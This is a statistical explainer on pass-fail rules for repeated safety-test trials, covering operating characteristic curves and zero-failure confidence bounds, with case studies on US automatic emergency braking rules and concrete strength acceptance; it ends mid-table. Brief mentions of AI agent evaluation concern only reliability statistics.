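# Pass-fail rules for safety tests with repeated trials

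## How a pass rule turns repeated trials into a verdict

A pass rule turns the results of several trials in a safety test into one verdict. Testers repeat trials because results vary. Two concrete cylinders from the same truck break at different loads, a car that stops short of a dummy on one approach may touch it on the next, and an AI model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. The rule may require every trial to pass, a set number of them, or just one, or it may apply to the average result. This choice can greatly change how often a product fails. A product that passes 95% of single trials fails a five-trial test nearly one time in four if every trial must pass, a common rule, and practically never if one pass is enough.

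A trial, or run, is one execution of the test on one unit or task. It gives a pass, a fail or a measurement that the tester compares with a limit, such as a minimum strength. The failure rate is the unknown probability that a trial fails under the stated conditions, and the trials provide evidence about it.

Readers of test standards often confuse three numbers: the limit on each result, the number of failures allowed, and the failure rate that a pass rules out. Suppose a standard for lifting cables requires five samples, each of which must hold 10 kilonewtons. The limit is 10 kilonewtons, and the number of failures allowed is zero. The standard does not state what share of the cables still in the warehouse could break under 10 kilonewtons even though the five samples held, and readers can easily mistake "no failures allowed" for "no failures to expect". Five passes are compatible with a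 failure rate of up to 45%. Raising the limit to 12 kilonewtons would force the maker to build stronger cables, but five passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at the higher load.

### Counting passes

Let *s* be the probability that a single trial passes, so the failure rate is *p* = 1 − *s*. Assume the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of any other. Under the all-must-pass rule, the probability of passing *n* trials is *s*^*n*, because independent probabilities multiply. The at-least-one rule fails a product only if every trial fails, so its pass probability is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. AI researchers call these two probabilities pass^k and pass@k, respectively, where k is the number of runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that they are used to answer different questions.

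A k-of-n rule lies in between. Its pass probability is the sum of the probabilities of every acceptable tally:

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *s*^*j* (1 − *s*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* trials pass. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives the same sum in its engineering handbook, in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, but counts failures up to an "acceptance number" *c*. A plan with *n* trials and *c* failures allowed is a k-of-n rule with *k* = *n* − *c*.

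A system that passes 95% of runs has a different chance of passing the test under each rule. It passes five of five runs with probability 0.95^5, or 0.77. If four of five suffice, it can also pass with a single failure in any of the five positions, which raises the probability to 0.98. With seven runs and five passes required, the probability is 0.996. Under the at-least-one rule, the system would fail a five-run test about three times in ten million.

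For pass-fail results, the average rule is a k-of-n rule in which *k* grows with *n*. An 80% threshold requires four passes in five trials or sixteen in twenty. With this threshold, a system that passes 95% of runs has a 0.98 chance of passing the test with five trials and a 0.997 chance with twenty. For a system that passes only 70% of runs, the chance falls from 0.53 to 0.24. If every trial must pass, the same increase in trials lowers the 95% system's chance from 0.77 to 0.36.

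### When the result is a measurement

The same split is sharper with measurements. Suppose results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose true mean lies *d* standard deviations above the limit. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a normal variable falls less than *x* standard deviations above its mean. A single result then meets the limit with probability Φ(*d*), which is 0.84 for *d* = 1.

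If every result must meet the limit, the minimum must meet it, which happens with probability Φ(*d*)^*n*. If only the average must meet it, the scatter partly cancels. The average of *n* independent results has a standard deviation √*n* times smaller than that of a single result, so the distance to the limit is *d*√*n* standard deviations instead of *d*, and the average passes with probability Φ(*d*√*n*). For *d* = 1 and five trials, the average passes with probability 0.99 and the minimum with probability 0.42. With twenty trials, the average is almost certain to pass, while the minimum passes 3% of the time.

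The reason is that an average settles towards the true mean as results accumulate, and a good product's true mean is on the right side of the limit. The minimum can only fall. Each further trial is another chance of an unlucky low result, and no high result afterwards can make up for it. (A poor product gains nothing from more trials under either rule. With its true mean half a standard deviation below the limit, it passes on the average 13% of the time with five trials and 1% with twenty.)

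A maker must therefore build in more design margin under the worst-result rule. Design margin is how far a product must beat the requirement to pass reliably. To pass a five-trial test 95% of the time, the true mean must be 0.74 standard deviations above the limit under the average rule and 2.32 under the worst-result rule. With twenty trials, the required margin falls to 0.37 standard deviations under the average rule but rises to 2.80 under the worst-result rule.

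A rule that allows no failures gives makers a reason to test fewer units, because each extra unit is another chance to fail. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes quality standards for medicines, has a "zero tolerance criterion" under which no tablet or capsule in a sample may have a dose that deviates too far. USP concedes in *Limit on Number of Large Deviations When Assessing Content Uniformity* that uncertainty over how to apply the criterion to more than 30 units "may inhibit the collection of uniformity data from large samples". One solution is to allow more failures in larger samples. The trade journal PharmTech describes a proposal by Sandell and colleagues for samples of 100 to 10,000 units that would allow roughly 4.8% of units to fall outside a band around the labelled dose.

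Despite its drawbacks, the worst-result rule guards against weak individual units, which the average rule can miss. In the example with *d* = 1, about 16% of units fall short of the limit, yet the average rule passes the product 99% of the time. That may be harmless where a load spreads over many units, but not where a person's life depends on one of them. An average-with-floor rule is a compromise that requires the average to meet the limit and each result to meet a lower floor. No simple formula gives its pass probability, since the average and the minimum come from the same results, but it cannot exceed the probability of meeting the harder condition alone. With *d* = 1, five trials and a floor one standard deviation below the limit, the pass probability is between 0.88 and 0.89.

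### Two ways for a test to go wrong

The operating characteristic (OC) curve describes any pass rule by plotting the probability of passing against the true failure rate or true quality. Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, credit it to Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, with refinements by Dodge and Romig. An ideal rule would pass every product better than the requirement and fail every worse one, so its curve would be vertical at the requirement. Real curves slope, which means two kinds of error are possible. The producer's risk is the probability that a good product fails the test, and the consumer's risk is the probability that a bad one passes.

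The table gives a few points on the curves of five rules, for independent trials.

| Pass rule | True success rate 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.97 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| At least 5 of 7 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.996 | over 0.999 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
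| 59 of 59 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

A maker and buyer might agree that a success rate of 99% is good and 80% is bad. A rule requiring five successes in five trials then has a producer's risk (the chance that a good product fails) of 5% and a consumer's risk (the chance that a bad product passes) of 33%. Requiring only five successes in seven trials nearly eliminates the producer's risk but raises the consumer's risk to 85%. If the rule requires 59 successes in 59 trials, hardly any bad products pass, but 45% of good ones fail.

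Changing the number of failures allowed mostly shifts risk from one party to the other, and reducing both risks takes more trials. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, in the British military's Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, gives the example of an artillery shell fuze. The plan is to fire nine and accept the design if fewer than four fail. A fuze that works only 70% of the time passes this test with probability 0.73, while a fuze with twice as many firings between failures (it works about 84% of the time) fails it with probability 0.045. The manual notes that this plan would probably suit the supplier but not the customer. Reducing both risks to 10% takes 60 firings, with the design rejected at the fourteenth failure.

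Setting a pass rule is harder when the specification names only one level of quality. In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (2013), Lenny Truett, of a US Air Force centre that advises on test design, considers a requirement of at most 10% failures, to be shown in 50 trials. The consumer's risk, which is the chance of passing a system that should fail, must be no more than 10%, so the rule can allow only one failure. A vendor with a true failure rate of 5% then passes just 28% of the time. Allowing two failures raises this to 54%, but exceeds the limit on consumer's risk. Because the same 10% failure rate marks both the quality that should pass and the quality that should fail, the two risks at that rate add up to one, and lowering either raises the other. Truett recommends specifying one failure rate that should pass and a higher one that should fail. If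 these are 10% and 20%, a test of 86 trials with 12 failures allowed holds both risks to about 10%. Narrowing the gap to 10% and 15% takes 288 trials.

Bakeer and Jäger note that the European concrete standard EN 206 sets conformity requirements but does not explicitly provide the operating characteristic (OC) curves, which show how often weak concrete would meet those requirements.

### What a clean sheet rules out

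A zero-failure test is an all-must-pass test whose author chose *n* to support a stated claim about the failure rate. The derivation takes two lines. A product with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Set that to 5% and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 trials with no failures. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299. The 95% confidence means that a product whose failure rate is at or above the stated level would pass every trial at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a product that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how common bad products are.

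Solving the formula for the failure rate gives an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the general form of this bound to plan small drug studies. Up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin may suffer irreversible hearing loss. Ruling out a rate that high can take as few as seven patients. If all seven receive a protective treatment alongside cisplatin and none loses hearing, the investigators can say with 90% confidence that the true rate with the treatment is under 31%.

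When the failure rate is small, *n* is about 3/*p* and the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with 100 operations without complications can exclude a complication rate above about 3%.

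Published bounds for the same result sometimes differ because some tables split the 5% between the two ends of an interval. *Assessing Pass/Fail Testing When There Are No Failures to Assess* (1997), from the medical-device magazine MD+DI, does this and puts the bound for 40 trials without a failure at 8.8%. The one-sided formula gives 7.2%, which is the natural choice when there are no failures because the lower end of the interval is already zero.

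Five passes in five trials give a lower bound on the success rate of 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, at 95% confidence, so a system that succeeds in 56% of runs could still have produced that result. Yet a rule requiring five passes in five would fail nearly a quarter of systems with a 95% success rate. A rule can be hard for a maker to pass while a pass remains weak evidence, because the difficulty depends on how many failures the rule allows and the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of trials. With so few trials, passing a more lenient rule is even weaker evidence. Exactly four successes in five trials, or five in seven, exclude only success rates below about 34%, and one success in five excludes only those below 1%.

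*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for releasing AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks for a business. For safety rules, it requires every run of every test case to pass, with three to five runs per case. This requirement is strict. With 20 cases and five runs each, an agent that obeys in 95% of runs would pass less than 1% of the time. For any one case, though, the violation rate could still be as high as 45% after five clean runs, or 63% after three. If the runs are independent, 100 clean runs together limit the average violation rate over the 20 cases to below about 3%. Passing is therefore stronger evidence about the average case than about the worst one.

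The more trials a system completes without a failure, the lower the upper bound on its failure rate. The engineering agent in *DUCTILE* (2026) correctly handled four irregularities in its input in all ten evaluation runs of a load-processing task at an aerospace manufacturer, which gives an upper bound of 26%. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 cases without a failure and derives a bound of about 0.5%, which it applies only to cases drawn from the same mixture of models and prompts.

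A tester can make good products more likely to pass, without weakening the claim, by allowing some failures and running more trials. Excluding a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence takes 59 trials if no failures are allowed, 93 if one is allowed and 124 if two are. A product that fails 1% of the time passes these tests with probability 0.55, 0.76 and 0.87 respectively. All three give the buyer the same assurance, but the longer tests reduce the maker's risk that a good product will be rejected. *What is the difference between an m-failure test and a 0-failure test?*, a help page from the statistics software company Minitab, similarly advises that a zero-failure test can save time on very reliable items but is impractical where at least one failure is likely. When trials produce measurements, tolerance limits can support a claim about individual units by using how far the results lie from the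 required limit as well as whether they met it.

An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. After ten clean runs, a rate of 26% can't be ruled out, but the runs are not evidence that the rate is that high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three for this pessimism, and adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds into one figure. It is mostly welcome in a pass-or-fail decision about a single hazard, but it can distort a comparison between two treatments. If one has 50 uneventful cases and the other has 500, the first can look ten times as dangerous when the only difference is how many people have had it.

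### The assumption underneath

These figures assume independent trials with a constant failure rate. Truett limits the OC method to tasks that testers repeat under the same conditions, so a pass on a dry road in daylight is not evidence of how the system will do on a wet road at night. Independence is harder to check. Samples made one after another on the same production line tend to be alike, and Bakeer and Jäger warn that ignoring this correlation can make acceptance probabilities too optimistic. In software tests, an earlier run can change the conditions for a later one, for instance by leaving behind an altered file.

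In an extreme case, one in twenty of a factory's batches is entirely bad and the rest are flawless. A unit picked at random passes 95% of the time, like the system in the earlier example. But five units from the same batch all pass with probability 0.95 instead of 0.77, because after the first unit the other four add no information. For the same reason, 59 good units from one batch provide no more evidence than one. To rule out a 5% failure rate for the factory's output, the tester would have to take one unit from each of 59 batches.

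## Automatic emergency braking: every run, five runs of seven, or the best run

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't done so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, tests how well cars stop under three programmes with different pass rules. In the standard for ordinary brakes, a driver may make several stops, and only the best one counts. The agency's consumer ratings have allowed a car to fail two runs of seven. Under the new AEB standard, a car fails if it touches the target in any run. Carmakers asked NHTSA in 2024 to allow some failed runs, and the agency refused that November.

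### Three pass rules from one agency

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135 governs the brakes of cars and light trucks. A human driver works the pedal in its tests, some of which allow several stops. When NHTSA first proposed the standard in 1985, it explained that repeated stops let test drivers "achieve a vehicle's best performance", which normally took three or four attempts. NHTSA (2024) repeated this explanation in its reply to the carmakers' petitions on AEB.

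This is an at-least-one rule, and it suits a brake test in which the driver's braking can vary. Suppose a driver gets the most out of the brakes on only 60% of stops. A car that can stop within the limit then has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in four attempts. Repeats don't help a car with weak brakes, because it can't stop within the limit however well it is driven. The agency declined to allow repeats in the standard's "hot stop" test because its drivers could achieve the required stop without them and the brakes had to be at the required temperature.

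The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) gives buyers safety information but doesn't decide whether a car may be sold. NHTSA describes a rule requiring five passes in seven runs as similar to NCAP's. The agency found that about 65% of new vehicles met the NCAP tests for braking behind another vehicle (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In December 2024 it updated these tests and added pedestrian braking. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the agency later postponed the changes from the 2026 to the 2027 model year at the industry's request.

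FMVSS No. 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires AEB on new cars and light trucks. In track tests, the car approaches a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin at up to 100 km/h and must not touch it. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and may not sell a model they can't certify, so a failure has far more serious consequences than a poor rating.

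The standard applies to any test run and sets no maximum number of runs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, objected that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed once. NHTSA's reply was mainly about wear. It wrote that the test is for hardware in as-new condition and that it would not treat a failure caused by worn parts as valid. It also considered any fixed cap on runs arbitrary.

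That answer deals with worn tyres but does not address the statistical complaint. A car with fresh tyres that avoids contact in 99% of runs has an even chance of touching the target at least once in 69 runs. Because the standard doesn't fix the number of runs, nobody can draw its operating characteristic curve. To work out how reliable a car needs to be, its maker has to guess how many runs the agency will make.

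### What the carmakers asked for

The petitions suggested three rules that would let a car pass despite a failed run: five good runs out of seven, three out of five, or, if the first run failed, success in each of the next three. For a car that avoids contact in 90% of runs, these rules give pass probabilities of 0.974, 0.991 and 0.973, compared with 0.90 for a single run. The 0.973 is the chance of passing the first run plus the chance of failing it and then passing the next three (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9³).

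The table repeats the calculation for better and worse cars under one test condition, assuming independent runs. The last row gives the results if the agency makes seven runs and requires the car to avoid contact in all of them.

| Pass rule | Car avoids contact in 50% of runs | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, which must pass | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| At least 5 of 7 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.974 | over 0.999 |
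| At least 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.991 | over 0.999 |
| One run, or three passes after a first failure | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.973 | over 0.999 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

A car that avoids contact in more than about 74% of runs is more likely to pass a five-of-seven rule than a single run, while a car below that rate is less likely to. The carmakers' request was therefore less one-sided than it may look, at least if the alternative is one run per condition. Three of five is more generous, since a car that hits the target in 30% of runs has a five in six chance of passing. The retest can only help the maker, because a car that passes its first run never has to repeat it.

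With so few runs, a pass under any of these rules would still tell a buyer little about the car's true success rate.

### Driver error and other causes of scatter

NHTSA gave two main reasons for refusing repeats. One was that the repeats in FMVSS 135 compensate for a human driver, whereas FMVSS 127 tests a system that brakes by itself. Where a test does require pressing the brake pedal, a robot does it. The agency pointed to other standards that follow the same logic. In a rollover-prevention test for heavy vehicles, NHTSA allows several attempts at a turn because the driver may make a mistake. A stability test for light vehicles uses preset steering inputs, so it has only one run for each combination of steering angle and direction.

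The history supports the agency's account of why FMVSS 135 has repeats, but it is a weaker reason for FMVSS 127 to omit them. Taking the driver out of the braking removes one source of variation, but results can still vary. In NHTSA's own 2023 research, one car avoided a braking vehicle ahead in two of five runs at 80 km/h, and a driver's inconsistent braking can't explain the difference between runs. The agency also conceded that the repeats in FMVSS 135 may absorb other kinds of variation, though it called this an ancillary effect of the standard's design.

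FMVSS 135 was also an awkward precedent for the carmakers. They cited it as proof that braking tests need several runs. But when NHTSA used FMVSS 135 results to show that existing brakes were strong enough, the Alliance replied that the two tests were fundamentally different because one involves a human driver. NHTSA quoted that reply in its response to the carmakers.

Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the agency's June 2026 proposal to adapt FMVSS 135 to driverless cars without brake pedals. The stopping distances would stay the same, and the measurement would start when the car's computer sends its braking command. If driver error is the only good reason to allow repeated stops, the test should not allow them for these cars.

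The Alliance had listed the age of the asphalt, headlamp aim and the design of the pedestrian dummy among the things that could change a result. NHTSA also argued that extra runs wouldn't help with these, because they stay the same from one run to the next at one site with the same equipment.

Repeating runs on one track does not protect a good car from differences between tracks, just as testing more units from a single bad batch does not correct for the batch. Suppose a particular car always stops too late on one track in ten because of the surface, and always passes on the others. Its chance of passing at a randomly chosen track is 0.90, whether the rule requires one run, three of five or five of seven. More runs help only with differences that vary from run to run. To protect the car from differences between tracks, the standard would have to specify the track more tightly, or the maker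 would have to build a car that copes with the worst permitted track.

Some items on the Alliance's list do change between runs, however. Clouds pass, brakes wear and the road warms up during the day. The Alliance gave figures for temperature: the friction coefficient of a road surface falls from about 0.98 at 2°C to about 0.92 at 50°C, which can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. A simple calculation gives a similar result. A car braking as hard as the surface allows stops in a distance of

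*v*² / (2*μg*),

where *v* is its speed, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. From 100 km/h, that is 40.1 metres on the cold surface and 42.7 on the hot one. From 50 km/h, the difference shrinks to about two-thirds of a metre, so heat matters mainly in the fastest tests.

NHTSA answered that its test conditions exclude rain, fog and smoke, and that the permitted temperatures are broadly those of older standards, which have worked well for years. One of the standards it named, FMVSS 135, lets a driver make up for a poor stop with a better one, and most cars beat its limits comfortably. The record of FMVSS 135 therefore shows that the temperature range is workable with repeats and wide margins, but the agency needed to show that it is workable without them.

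The remaining variation comes from the AEB system itself, such as small differences in when it recognises an obstacle. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h in which the moment of braking, measured as time left before impact, varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car covers 1.7 metres in that time. NHTSA says manufacturers control this variation and should leave enough margin to absorb it. Its 2024 forecast, which may well prove right, was that cars designed for the standard would vary less than the ones it had tested, none of which were built to meet it.

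### One verdict on many conditions

The pass probabilities above are for one test condition. FMVSS 127 has many, and a car has to comply in all of them. The conditions vary in speed, lighting, the movement of the target and the gap to the vehicle ahead. In the test with a braking lead vehicle, for instance, the gap can be anything from 12 to 40 metres.

Take 40 runs, one in each of 40 conditions, and a car that avoids contact in 99% of runs. Its chance of avoiding contact in all 40 is 0.99^40, or 0.67. A car with a 90% rate has a chance of 1.5%. Forgiving some failures in each condition helps a great deal, although it doesn't make the problem disappear:

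| Pass rule in each of 40 conditions | Car avoids contact in 90% of runs | 99% | Rate needed to pass all 40 conditions 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, which must pass | 0.015 | 0.67 | 99.87% |
| At least 5 of 7 | 0.35 | 0.999 | 96.6% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.71 | over 0.999 | 94.8% |
| One run, or three passes after a first failure | 0.33 | 0.988 | 97.9% |

The last column shows why the carmakers cared. To be reasonably sure of passing with one run per condition, a maker needs a car that touches the target no more than about once in 780 runs, compared with once in 29 under the five-of-seven rule.

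The 40 conditions are an illustration, and real conditions aren't equally hard. A car may be nearly perfect at 40 km/h in daylight and unreliable at 80 km/h or in the dark. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time in 39 conditions and half the time in the remaining one, its average success rate is 98.7%, but its chance of passing all 40 with one run each is 0.48. Requiring five passes in seven runs would lower that chance to about 0.23, because seven runs are more likely than one to reveal the weak condition. A carmaker with one bad scenario should want to improve the car's performance in that scenario or change the scenario's limit. Repeats would mainly help a car with a small failure rate spread over many scenarios.

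The extra braking margin this takes depends on why the car fails. Suppose its stopping point varies from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre. Its average stopping point must then be about 1.5 metres short of the target to reach 99.87%, and about 0.9 metres short to reach 96.6%. At 80 km/h, the additional 0.6 metres means braking only about 0.03 seconds earlier. But if the car sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian in the dark at all, a larger margin does not help, and the maker needs better sensors or software.

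### What the test cars managed

In 2024, NHTSA had to show that its requirement was practicable, meaning that carmakers could meet it by September 2029. None of the cars in its 2020 research had met every requirement. One car in its 2023 research came close. It avoided contact in every lead-vehicle and pedestrian test except three of the five tests with a braking lead vehicle, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. NHTSA added that the car cost less than the market average, so compliance need not require expensive new technology.

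The agency also cited a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that tests and rates cars. The share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle target at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year. This is the most relevant figure in the dispute, because it counts only cars that succeeded every time, and it is the agency's best evidence of rapid progress. However, it covers one scenario at one speed, and 44% of the 2024 cars hit the target at least once.

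The Alliance drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same research. At 64 km/h and above, fewer than half of the tested vehicles avoided the lead vehicle in every run. At 72 km/h, the highest speed in that set of tests, only two models avoided it in every run. In pedestrian tests at 16 km/h, the lowest speed, cars failed more than a quarter of the runs. In pedestrian tests at 65 km/h in the dark, no car passed every run.

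The two sides judged the evidence by different pass rules. NHTSA relied on at least one car having managed each scenario, though not always the same car and not always on every run. That is close to applying an at-least-one rule to the whole industry. It shows that the necessary sensors and brakes exist, but it can't show that a single production model will avoid contact in every condition on every run, as the standard requires.

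In response to this gap, the agency pointed out that US law allows it to set standards that force makers to develop better technology, and argued that a standard can be practicable even if no current car meets every part of it. It also took the best results as proof that AEB was mature enough not to need repeated trials. The Alliance called this inconsistent, since NHTSA expected large benefits because most existing systems fell short. NHTSA replied that the benefits come from bringing the whole fleet up to a level that some cars had already reached. Both statements can be true, but the case for repeated trials rests on reliability, and a best performer can show that a level of braking is possible long before ordinary models deliver it reliably.

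Toyota and Volkswagen also proposed relaxing the limit to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. That would have turned all three of the near-miss car's failures into passes, which repeated runs might not have done. NHTSA estimated that allowing such contact with pedestrians would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and one death a year. It put the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of the pedestrian requirement. NHTSA gave no comparable estimate in its reply on repeated runs, so it is unclear how much a five-of-seven rule would have reduced safety.

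### The risk of braking for nothing

The carmakers' main safety objection was that a strict test could make cars brake when there is no danger. An AEB system has to predict a collision from incomplete information. If it brakes late, the car may not stop in time. If it brakes early, it may do so for a pedestrian who was about to step back, and the driver behind may run into the car. When a standard counts every late stop as a failure, makers have a reason to design systems that brake earlier.

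The Alliance supported this with a simulation. In one scenario, where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, a narrow car had about 0.35 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and start braking, and only 0.15 seconds at the extremes of the permitted tolerances. NHTSA confirmed that the scenario was stricter than it had intended and changed the positions of the vehicles in the test, but it did not accept that the error showed a wider problem.

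NHTSA called the general objection about false braking speculative. The petitioners had provided no data showing that false braking would increase, and the agency knew of none. The agency assumed in its own analysis that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars, and noted that estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs. On those figures, the costs would exceed the benefits only if extra rear-end crashes wiped out about 94% of the benefits. The agency had estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year and bring net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. It expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

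This comparison is a good argument for having an AEB standard. It is little help in choosing a rule for repeated runs, because the carmakers' alternative would also have produced most of those benefits. That choice depends on how many lives the last gain in reliability saves and how many crashes it causes through false braking, and neither side had those numbers.

FMVSS 127 contains two tests for false activation. They can catch a badly tuned system, but not one that brakes wrongly once in several thousand trips. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a false-activation rate of one in 1,000. NHTSA acknowledged that it couldn't anticipate every situation or repeat the tests often enough for a robust estimate. It plans to handle the remaining false activations through recalls, as it has with existing AEB systems. The standard is therefore much stricter about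 failure to brake, which a track test can measure, than about false activation, which shows up mostly on the road.

The Alliance considered it unfair to rely on recalls to address a side effect of the standard. It compared the situation to early air bags, which injured some occupants because they inflated so forcefully. NHTSA rejected the comparison, arguing that the old air bag standard made that force necessary, whereas no part of FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake when there is no obstacle. A maker that meets the standard by making its system oversensitive has built a defective system. Whether makers can avoid this depends on how much sensors improve, which was also the point in dispute over practicability.

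Volkswagen submitted data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe that complied with UN Regulation No. 152, an international AEB regulation that lets drivers switch the system off. Over more than 12 million trips, drivers did so in fewer than one trip in 20,000. The carmakers used this to argue that an off switch would do little harm, but NHTSA refused to allow one, saying that European roads and driving habits are different. The data also suggest that false braking rarely annoyed these drivers enough to make them turn the system off, although a driver may put up with an occasional false alarm. This finding may not apply to the United States, both for the reasons NHTSA gave and because the cars met a different standard.

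### The proposed delay to 2031

The Alliance sued in January 2025 to block FMVSS 127. The court paused the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the standard (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032.

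NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposal with 60 days for public comment, though its title suggests a final decision. Some outlets reported the extension as final, including FenderBender, whose *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* said the agency "has extended" the deadline.

NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary NCAP tests in which 2025 model-year cars had trouble "consistently avoiding contact" at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, the agency had cited the pace of improvement as a reason to expect compliance by 2029, but its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In the proposal, as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency warned that makers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles.

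These results strengthen the carmakers' case that the 2029 date was too early, but they don't settle whether a car should pass with five good runs out of seven. A system that often misses pedestrians in the dark would fail under that rule too, and the announcement doesn't include the run-by-run results needed to separate cars with such systems from cars that fail once in a hundred runs. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, noting that the original deadline gave the industry more than five years from the adoption of the standard in 2024 and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. But having some form of AEB is much easier than avoiding contact in every run, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how many cars are ready.

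NHTSA's announced changes would clarify the tolerances for test speeds and add a procedure for checking that a car detects AEB malfunctions. They do not include repeated runs, but the agency asked for comments and performance data on practicability and false braking, the two questions on which it had found the carmakers' evidence insufficient in 2024.

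## Concrete and steel: an average with a floor under each result

ACI 318, the building code published by the American Concrete Institute (ACI), has an average-with-floor rule for structural concrete. An American concrete producer can use this rule to calculate its target strength, and therefore how much margin it needs, whereas a carmaker preparing for FMVSS 127 has to guess its margin.

To test a delivery, a technician fills cylindrical moulds with fresh concrete, and a laboratory crushes the cylinders after 28 days. One strength test is the average of at least two 6-by-12-inch cylinders or three 4-by-8-inch cylinders. According to ACI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the average of any three consecutive tests must equal or exceed the specified strength. No single test may fall more than 500 psi (pounds per square inch) below the specified strength, or more than 10% below it if it is over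 5,000 psi. These rules are from the 2019 edition of the code, ACI 318-19. The newer edition, ACI CODE-318-25, changes the provisions on deep foundations and earthquake design, among others, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update*.

For 4,000 psi concrete, the floor is 3,500 psi. ForConstructionPros' *Avoid the False Alarm for Low-Strength Concrete* gives an example in which tests of 3,960 and 3,745 psi are acceptable, because both are above the floor and the averages of three tests stay above 4,000. Results of 4,600, 4,300 and 3,400 would fail because the last is below the floor, even though they average 4,100. A set of 3,900, 4,000 and 3,950 would also fail, because its average is 3,950, although no result is more than 100 psi below 4,000.

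### From the pass rule to a target strength

Let *f*′c be the specified strength, *s* the standard deviation of the producer's tests, and *f*′cr the "required average strength", the true average the producer must aim for. ACI's formulas limit the chance of failing each criterion to about 1%. A normally distributed result falls more than 2.326 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time.

The average of three independent tests has a standard deviation of *s*/√3. For only 1% of such averages to fall below *f*′c, the target must be

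*f*′cr = *f*′c + 2.326*s*/√3 = *f*′c + 1.34*s*.

A single test has the full standard deviation *s*, but its limit is 500 psi lower. For only 1% of tests to fall below that limit, the target must be

*f*′cr = *f*′c + 2.33*s* − 500.

The producer must use the higher of the two targets. The US military's guide specification for concrete, UFGS, gives both formulas and requires the standard deviation to come from at least 30 consecutive tests. When the specified strength *f*′c is above 5,000 psi, the floor is 0.9*f*′c, so the second formula becomes 0.9*f*′c + 2.33*s*.

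The table gives the targets for 4,000 psi concrete. The last column shows how often a single test would fall below the floor if the producer used only the formula for the average.

| Standard deviation (psi) | Target from the average (psi) | Target from the floor (psi) | Tests below 3,500 psi at the target from the average |
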